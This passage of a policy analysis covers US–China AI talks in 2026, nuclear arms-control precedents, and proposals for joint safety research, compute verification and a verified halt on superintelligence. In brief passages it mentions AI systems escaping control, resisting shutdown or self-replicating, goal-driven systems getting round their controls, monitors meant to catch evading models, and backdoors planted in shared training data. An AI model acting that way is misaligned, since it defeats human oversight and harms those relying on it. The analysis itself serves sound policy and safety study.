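Bessent's list, from a speech in New York on 10 November, overlaps only partly with this one. Both include warnings about incidents. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention these subjects. Yuyuan Tantian also wants a broader discussion in which China participates fully and more countries are heard, which Bessent did not mention.

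### Whether the November dialogue took place

On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. A week later, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The Chinese magazine Caixin was then still describing the next session as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the session took place. The trade council held a video meeting on 13 November, but the Chinese commerce ministry did not list AI among the topics.

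Officials could have met privately. The White House might also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Neither would be much of a working session. Officials also had time to prepare. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the summit.

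### Shenzhen

Both governments report that the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wants the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese original, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), uses *anquan*, a broader word than the English "security".

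Xinhua presents this as Xi's position and does not claim that Trump agreed. It reports that Trump wants more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only joint decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the two governments' new name for their relationship. It does not mention whether the plan will include AI.

American officials described more definite results. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology. Xinhua's Chinese account does not mention guardrails.

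The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving more than one version of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", while in another they need to be involved only before a major operation. The difference would matter, for example, for a ship's defences, which may have to shoot down a missile within seconds. A rule about every military decision would require a person to approve each shot, while a rule about major operations might not apply at all.

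"Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves each target or only switches the system on. The Chinese account contains nothing about military decisions, though the agreement would be consistent with Xi's general wish for human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The 2024 nuclear understanding is narrower than what Bessent described, but it is better evidence because China confirmed it.

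### Why officials hold back

Two and a half years of contact have produced little that would bind either government. People have proposed at least five reasons for this, and the public record should look different depending on which are correct.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Dispute over values | Officials raise censorship or human rights, and drafts stall over the wording |
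| Fear of losing the race | Officials agree to exchange information but refuse to limit development |
| Chinese suspicion of containment | Beijing resists American tests and thresholds and wants other countries involved |
| Bargaining over chips | Cooperation on safety grows or shrinks with China's access to chips |
| Doubt that loss of control is near | Officials concentrate on misuse and are in no hurry about escaping systems |

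The reasons can overlap, and officials may not state their real ones in public. Still, some expectations fit the record much better than others.

The evidence is strongest for American fear of losing the race. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent said that "we can't pause". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue he outlined in November includes no commitment to slow development. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. American officials have reason to talk this way to voters whatever they think privately, but their actions are consistent with what they say. They have accepted a dialogue, warnings and exchanges of testing methods, none of which would delay an American model.

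The race also affects how much either side wants to talk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told News Times that Washington was at first relaxed about including China in safety discussions, partly because it was confident of its technological lead. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 weakened that confidence and made American policymakers more competitive. But stronger Chinese models also gave the United States more reason to care about how China tests them, as the Carnegie Endowment argued in May. It expected Chinese models to soon pose risks comparable to those of Mythos. The agreements of 2026 came after DeepSeek's rise, so a closer race has not stopped the two governments from talking, though it may have made them less willing to accept limits.

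The evidence on China's position is mostly second-hand. Analysts in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting* thought Beijing was unlikely to agree to significant guardrails in May. The Standard described China as set on narrowing the American lead, which would give it a reason to avoid rules that keep it behind.

Chinese suspicion of containment is easier to document. In Geneva, Chinese officials used a meeting about AI risk to protest against American restrictions. Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators warned that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI, according to Asia Times. They also claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. The restrictions on Mythos gave grounds for this suspicion, since Chinese banks could not use the model to look for their own weaknesses.

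Beijing's suspicion seems to affect the form of cooperation it will accept more than whether it will cooperate. Beijing itself proposed an AI dialogue before the May summit. It also welcomed the September agreement, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports. Suspicion fits Yuyuan Tantian's wish for full Chinese participation and a larger role for other countries, and it would make Chinese officials wary of tests designed only by Americans.

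The talks have been closely linked to chips throughout. In May, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, joined Trump's plane in Alaska on the way to Beijing. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai treats advanced chips as a central issue of the Beijing summit. Holding the AI dialogue within trade talks also makes it easy for one side to offer safety cooperation in return for hardware.

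Events in November tested whether the two governments were trading chips for cooperation on AI safety. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. If China had been offering safety cooperation in exchange for chips, Xi would have had a good reason to withdraw the offer, but he still called for coordination on AI risks. China may also want American chips less than it did. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they could buy under licence, as they tried to build their own. China may have delayed the November dialogue in retaliation for the new restrictions, but no official has said so. Bargaining over chips therefore explains where the talks take place better than why they have achieved so little.

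Doubt that loss of control is near is the hardest reason to test, because officials seldom give probabilities. Interest in the talks rose after Mythos showed what a hacker could do with a model, and Bessent's warning to the banks was about attackers. This is what one would expect if both governments considered misuse urgent and escape a more distant problem. The state-affiliated Chinese think tank mentioned earlier ranks escape as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the problem distant.

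The incident channel is partial evidence against this view, since a government that thought accidents impossible would not need one. But a channel is easy to maintain, and a government might want one even if it saw only a one in a thousand chance of a serious escape that year. The same government would probably not delay a valuable model over so small a risk. Doubt about the danger and fear of losing the race therefore reinforce each other, because the more remote officials think the danger is, the less of their lead they will give up to avoid it.

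A dispute over values has the least support. No public account of the 2026 talks suggests that the two sides argued about censorship or human rights in connection with AI, or that either rejected wording about them. The closest thing is the Chinese foreign ministry's rejection of political divisions in AI in mid-November, reported in EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*. Judging by China's earlier declarations, the ministry was probably objecting to American efforts to exclude China, not to the content American models produce. Values may still contribute indirectly, since Americans might more readily trust a democracy with the same models, but in public, reluctance to trust China would look the same as fear of losing the race.

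### Whether silence about values means separation

Content values barely appear in the public record of these talks. Neither government's account of the September agreement mentions core socialist values, free speech or political neutrality in AI, and neither does Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he apparently meant the two countries, and he did not ask either to change. Yuyuan Tantian comes a little closer to content when it mentions that deepfakes could damage social trust. Many Americans share that worry, though the two governments might disagree about which deepfakes damage trust.

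The negotiators have probably kept AI control and AI values apart deliberately. The best argument for this is that both governments care about AI content at home. Chinese regulators put violations of core socialist values first in their list of risks, but Yuyuan Tantian left them out of its proposed agenda. The Trump administration told its own testers to look for Party narratives in Chinese models, but Bessent did not include this among the subjects he expected to discuss with Beijing. Officials on both sides may have concluded that raising the subject would end the talks.

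The negotiators have published nothing about values, but they have also published no tests, thresholds or procedures. If they had agreed on a test for models that resist shutdown, or on a list of reportable incidents, without mentioning values, that would be good evidence that AI control can be separated from AI values. So far the two governments have agreed to exchange views, which is too early a stage for their differences in values to prevent agreement.

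The silence on values is therefore mainly a sign that the talks are shallow. But it is also evidence against the stronger objection that Washington and Beijing must settle their differences over values before they can discuss control, because they have already started discussing it. The nuclear understanding is stronger evidence, since it is a confirmed agreement about control that does not refer to values. However, it concerned a decision that neither president wanted to hand over to AI anyway, and it raised no difficult cases about speech.

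Disagreements over what counts as loss of control will arise if officials try to define the incidents they have promised to report. The Tsinghua glossary defines the term so broadly that Beijing could report a chatbot for starting to answer questions about Tiananmen, while an American official who received the warning might think the chatbot had become more truthful. The two governments could exclude such cases by limiting the reporting channel to systems that attack networks, copy themselves or ignore a stop command. They have not publicly done so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

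## Which joint research and agreements could work without shared values

American and Chinese officials have agreed to talk about AI, but they haven't yet assigned their experts any joint work. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated more despite having less in common. They disagreed about elections, property and religion, yet they shared a way of locking nuclear weapons and later measured each other's test explosions. These are the best precedents for the claim that countries can cooperate on AI control without sharing values, though differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken them.

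### Locks for nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both governments clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. They draw on *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

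It also helped that American and Soviet experts already knew each other. RAND's 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* notes that a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing the locks with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing them. American officials also feared that firmer control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, so that the locks would increase the overall danger.

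The locks resemble control alignment in that they make a weapon obey its principal, whoever that is, so American engineers did not have to approve of the Soviet leadership. But a lock is a separate part that adds nothing to a bomb's power, whereas developers train obedience into the same weights that hold a model's skills, and a model that reliably follows instructions is worth more to its owner. Soares and colleagues also showed that a goal-maximising system may have a reason to get around its controls, which a warhead cannot try to do.

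### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check compliance, and the dispute held up ratification for more than a decade. In 1987 senior specialists from their weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the governments decided to settle the dispute by experiment. According to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of American and Russian laboratory cooperation, each country would explode a device at its own test site, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, while scientists from both countries measured the explosion on site.

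According to *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, each team brought its own instruments because the purpose was to compare methods. They carried out the tests on 17 August and 14 September 1988. The White House said the tests had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX, the method it already preferred, and that Moscow should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was not a neutral judge, but the two sides did agree on how to verify the treaty, and they ratified it in 1990.

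Several participants thought the personal contact mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, called the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists the main result. Another Soviet scientist, Evgeny Avrorin, recalled that the teams built up trust step by step. The scientists came to trust each other through the work and did not need that trust to begin. But political goodwill did come first, since the same history describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. Washington showed little such goodwill before the Shenzhen summit, tightening its chip controls on China three days earlier.

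An explosion has a single yield, and instruments from two countries should give roughly the same figure, but no comparable number exists for how controllable a model is. A model that stops on command during an inspection may not do so in another setting, and its developer can retrain it the next day. The test-ban scientists also worked from a signed treaty that already set a limit, whereas American and Chinese experts would have to develop a method of checking before their governments had agreed on what to check.

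### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic analysis of what the two countries could study together. They consider four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could *advance the frontier*, making dangerous abilities available sooner to everyone. It could *help the rival* more than it helps the leading country. It could *expose secrets* about other sensitive technologies, for example if a study of AI cyberattacks required details of a country's power grid. It could also *open a way to do harm*, for example if one partner hid a backdoor in software that both will use.

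They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main concerns | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a training run used | Inspectors see sensitive hardware; a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States bend standards to their own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | Harder |
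| Evaluations | Measuring a model's skill at cyberattacks | Test methods reveal secrets or improve the rival's models | Harder |

Verification is easier because it mostly confirms what the owner of a system has declared. An evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, while a verifier would only check whether the developer's account of that data is true. The partners can also limit what a verifier sees. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could also inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against backdoors by developing verification software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

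Protocols are easier for a different reason: they record what both sides already know, so neither has much to leak. The danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies tend to use international standards to advance their own interests, and that governments could take over the process at the expense of the science.

Infrastructure is riskier because computers that run safety experiments can also train a better model. Evaluations are riskier because measuring a dangerous ability properly requires getting the model to perform at its best, and the techniques for doing that can be valuable in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models.

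These judgments are reasoned opinions about broad categories, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area. They also mention exceptions within the harder areas, one of which is especially relevant to control alignment. Companies are starting to surround models with systems that monitor them for misbehaviour, and researchers can test how well these systems catch a model that tries to get past them. Bucknall and colleagues think that working together on such tests would not carry the same risks as testing the models directly.

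Another exception is less useful for separating control from values. Bucknall and colleagues suggest focusing on tests of whether models produce false or biased content, to avoid exposing secrets. These tests may be safe for national security because they need no knowledge of weapons, but they still involve values, since Beijing and Washington would first have to agree on which statements about Taiwan are false.

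American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the leading foreign partner of American authors on AI safety, but most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. These figures exclude 2023 and 2024, for which data are incomplete, so they are little help in judging the effect of recent tensions. They also combine research on control with research on bias and privacy, so they are stronger evidence that the two countries' scientists can work together than that they do so on runaway systems.

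### What remains after the values are gone

The main difficulty for joint research is that a project with no values in it can still have capability externalities, meaning that it also helps make AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, involves values and also has capability externalities. Research without political content is therefore often unsafe to share.

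Interpretability research requires little agreement on values. However, RAND reports that a few discoveries in this field have inspired designs that make AI systems more efficient without making them safer. Such designs particularly help developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese companies are under American export controls. RAND similarly warns that developers can use tests of cyberattack skills to train AI systems in those skills.

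Joint research has also had large effects on capabilities when capabilities were the aim. Microsoft set up a research institute in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues count this as a great advance in the field. Nobody could have confined the benefits to one country. Safety research would presumably have smaller side effects on capabilities, but they would spread in the same way.

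The earlier ranking of methods by how much prior agreement they require therefore has to be combined with the four risks. The scores below cover both for four possible projects, from 0 (almost none) to 3 (a great deal). They are rough judgments based on the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues, and most could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Project | Value content | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
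|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident definitions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compute verification | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests for dangerous autonomy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint preference data | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Shared incident definitions score well if they cover only failures of control, but their value-content score would rise to 3 if Chinese officials added threats to social stability. The definitions would be useful immediately because the incident channel needs them.

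Compute verification, which checks how developers use their computing power, has the least to do with values but is not the safest project. An inspector inside a data centre may learn about its chips and security systems, and a partner that helps design the checks may build in a way to cheat.

Tests for dangerous autonomy, such as self-replication, require the two sides to agree on a threshold. The larger problem is that a good set of tests shows a developer what to train for.

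Joint preference data scores badly on almost everything. If the partners deleted every political question and kept only examples about coding, mathematics and following instructions, the score for value content would fall from 3 to perhaps 1. The other scores would hardly change, because the remaining examples are the ones that make an assistant useful. A malicious partner could still slip in examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a particular word.

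Based on the table, incident definitions seem a better place to start than anything that involves training models together. Compute verification is harder to judge because it depends on what inspectors can detect. Adding up a row would be misleading, since a government might reject a project over one serious risk even if the others were low.

### What verification can show

Scientists from both countries are already working on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine what the two countries could and could not check together. The co-authors include Chinese and Western researchers, Ding among them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists certain verification methods as areas where competitors could usefully cooperate.

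*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check what a data centre is doing without trusting its processors. The verifier monitors all data passing between the data centre's computers and the outside world, and records it as short, timestamped codes called hashes, which change if the data changes. The owner declares what work the computers did and, if the verifier later asks for proof, must show that this work matches the recorded traffic. A match would indicate that the computers were not also doing undeclared work.

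This requires no agreement on values, since a hash is the same in both countries. But the method covers only data centres the verifier knows about, and finding secret ones is a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, cites an estimate that outsiders could detect a facility with as much computing power as 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The estimate comes from a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not how small a facility must be to escape notice. The survey also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what either should do after catching the other cheating.

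Even perfect checks on chips would reveal little about control alignment. They could show how much computing a company used to train a model, but not whether the model stops when told. To check that, an inspector would have to run the model, preferably with access to its weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. So far, the best checks that don't require shared values measure how much AI a country builds, and only indirectly how well it controls that AI.

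### Four proposals

Experts disagree about how much the two countries should attempt. RAND is the most cautious and wants to discuss procedures but hold back technology. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment goes further and wants each country to make its own AI safer while exchanging some methods. Knight and Singer want still closer cooperation on tests and safeguards. Researchers at MIRI want both governments to stop developing superintelligence and each to check that the other has stopped.

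| Proposal | Agreement on values | Trust | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement without technology transfer | On some definitions | Little, but it may build some | Little |
| AI safety in parallel | None | None | None |
| Joint work on tests and safeguards | On which dangers are severe | Some | Little |
| Verified halt | More to end it than to begin it | As little as possible | Extensive |

### Talking about procedures

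RAND would have the talks mostly avoid technical matters and cover risk management, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It expects the United States to learn something too, because China's existing AI regulations all require some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers have mainly discussed the idea. Regular meetings would also build the kind of contact between experts that helped with the nuclear locks.

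Withholding technology may achieve little, since skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods. RAND partly accepts this but replies that a lead of a few months could still be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a reasonable reply for methods that improve capabilities, but delaying a method that mainly prevents accidents makes an accident more likely in those months.

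RAND's stronger argument is about what people do with safer technology. Giving China "seatbelts and brakes" could help it to drive faster. If Chinese officials had more confidence in their AI systems, they might put them in charge of weapons or power grids sooner, as American officials feared that Pakistan would do with its missiles. Suppose a method cuts the risk of disaster by 25% each time someone uses an AI system in a dangerous setting. The total risk is then

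0.75 × (new number of uses ÷ old number of uses)

compared with 1 before. If use grows by more than a third, the total risk rises. The same arithmetic applies to American companies, however, and nobody proposes keeping safety research from them.

Discussing procedures avoids leaks, but it does not completely avoid values. The two sides can stick to numbers when they discuss chip inspections, but to discuss red lines they have to settle what counts as unacceptable harm. The subjects RAND prefers are the ones where diplomats can most easily hide a disagreement behind general wording.

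### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) considers binding agreements with real force probably impossible for now and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would exchange information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus. This is coordination in the sense used earlier, with a small amount of shared learning.

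The plan depends on sharing methods that do much more for safety than for capability. Sheehan's example is a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a scale on which to measure either. But they can show what the judgment depends on. Let p be the chance that a Chinese model causes a catastrophe that reaches the United States, L the harm it would do there, and K what the United States would lose if Chinese models became twice as capable. If the loss grows in proportion to capability, sharing pays when

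0.25 × p × L > 0.02 × K

or p × L > 0.08 × K. If L is 1,000 and K is 100, p has to be above 0.8%. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should share the technique, and one who puts it at 0.1% should keep it. Both could agree completely about the technique and about Chinese censorship. Their disagreement would be about how likely a disaster is.

Sheehan concedes that testing for an ability can come close to building it. If an exchange seems too risky, the two sides could discuss general approaches to testing instead of the details. RAND's advice differs mainly in how much it would have the two sides share by default.

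Another objection is that, if nobody checks, Chinese officials could claim to take a risk very seriously and do nothing. Sheehan replies that the aim is to learn how well they understand the problem, not to trust their intentions. A long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. That is plausible, and such conversations would help correct the assumption in each capital that the other is racing recklessly. But knowing how to make AI safe doesn't guarantee doing it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), summarising earlier comparisons of the two countries, notes that Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice of defining and testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it.

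Sheehan also thinks the United States could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, which grew out of rules on information. He advises studying how the system works without copying the parts that conflict with free speech. An American regulator could fairly easily borrow a filing procedure or a way of writing technical standards. This would be a practical case of separating control from values, though with the United States borrowing from China, while people in Washington usually worry about the reverse.

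The two governments may well try this plan because it requires so little of them, and Bessent already expects them to exchange testing methods. Sheehan would end the talks if China offered safety measures only in return for chips, arguing that a half-hearted concession would not make any model safer. Sheehan also admits that the approach may not be enough. It does nothing to slow a race, and each country remains exposed to the risks of precautions the other decides not to take.

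### Sharing how to test

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. Experts could discuss how to organise red-teaming and how to use other AI models to help with it, but they would keep the specific tricks to themselves.

Knight and Singer apply this to biology as well. In a *wet-lab proxy study*, people with different levels of expertise try a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, some with an AI system's help and some with only published literature. The difference in success between the two groups measures the AI system's uplift, which Chinese content tests do not capture. American and Chinese scientists could compare methods for running such studies safely without revealing which questions drew useful answers from the model.

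Knight and Singer propose a similar division for safeguards. Tools outside the model, such as content filters, limits on what an agent may do and restrictions on users, would be open for discussion, but anything that requires access to the model's inner workings would be excluded. This protects trade secrets well, but it creates a problem for the separation claim, because filters and restrictions on users are also basic tools of censorship. Interpretability research needs far less agreement on values, yet they would exclude it because it reveals too much about how companies build their models. Limits on what an agent may do are probably the best subject on their list, since an engineer can stop an agent from copying itself without judging anything it writes.

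Knight and Singer accept that different legal and cultural traditions will affect what each country regards as a risk, but they think the two can still agree on a few severe dangers that plainly threaten both. They cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of twin babies to try to make them resistant to HIV. After a worldwide scientific backlash, the Chinese government punished He and brought its rules closer to international ones, at least on paper. The case shows that Beijing will accept foreign safety standards when a scandal makes them attractive. But editing embryos offered China no great strategic advantage, so it gave up little by outlawing the practice.

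This proposal needs more trust than Sheehan's, because a partner that learns how to organise attacks on its own models also learns something about attacking other people's. Knight and Singer argue that the Geneva talks failed partly because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats. They propose including Chinese researchers who have ties to the government but work outside it. This might improve the discussion, but it would not stop the government from using what the researchers learned.

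### Stopping instead of sharing

A verified halt avoids most of these worries about shared research because it calls for less research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

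Limits on computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After n years, a developer could match the best model allowed today with

10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ

calculations. After four years that is about 1.2 × 10²², and a few months later it drops below the level at which runs need approval. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some AI research as well, and admit that this is normally a bad idea.

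The ban on research is much harder to check than the limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers of about half the innovations behind two leading models used fewer than eight H100s. A team could legally keep that many without monitoring, and inspectors cannot reliably find every such group. The facility that *How to Catch a GPU* describes as detectable would be 625 times the size of the largest unmonitored one that the halt allows.

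Scher therefore lists 28 possible measures, many of which involve monitoring people. Governments could reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families, interview researchers, place auditors in companies or obtain international search warrants. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so inspectors would have a limited group to follow. But AI systems, which can be copied and are harder to find than scientists, may soon do most of this research.

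Enforcing these measures brings political values back in. Two governments might agree on a ban without discussing free speech, then disagree about whether inspectors may read a scientist's messages. An American court would probably object to this sooner than a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that superintelligence controlled by a few people would endanger freedom far more. That argument would persuade only someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly close.

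Arms control provides models for some of the checking. The draft treaty in the full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows a rule from Cold War agreements that lets each side watch the other with satellites and intercepted signals and forbids interference with that monitoring. It also provides for short-notice inspections, based on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher notes that no country has yet demanded such an inspection under that convention, which leaves some doubt about how one would work between two hostile powers.

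Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, which might look much like Sheehan's plan in practice. They also argue against continuing development and relying on AI systems to solve alignment, because early systems may be too weak to solve it and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. Their reply to people who fear losing the race is that a halt would bind everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

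A halt to building superintelligence would need little agreement on values at the start, because neither country would have to decide what a superintelligence should do. Someone who fears a takeover by machines and someone who fears mass unemployment could both support it. Ending the halt would be harder. Scher and colleagues want researchers to first show years of success at alignment, and suggest that leaders may also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. In that case, the United States and China would have to agree on how much power is too much for one group to hold.
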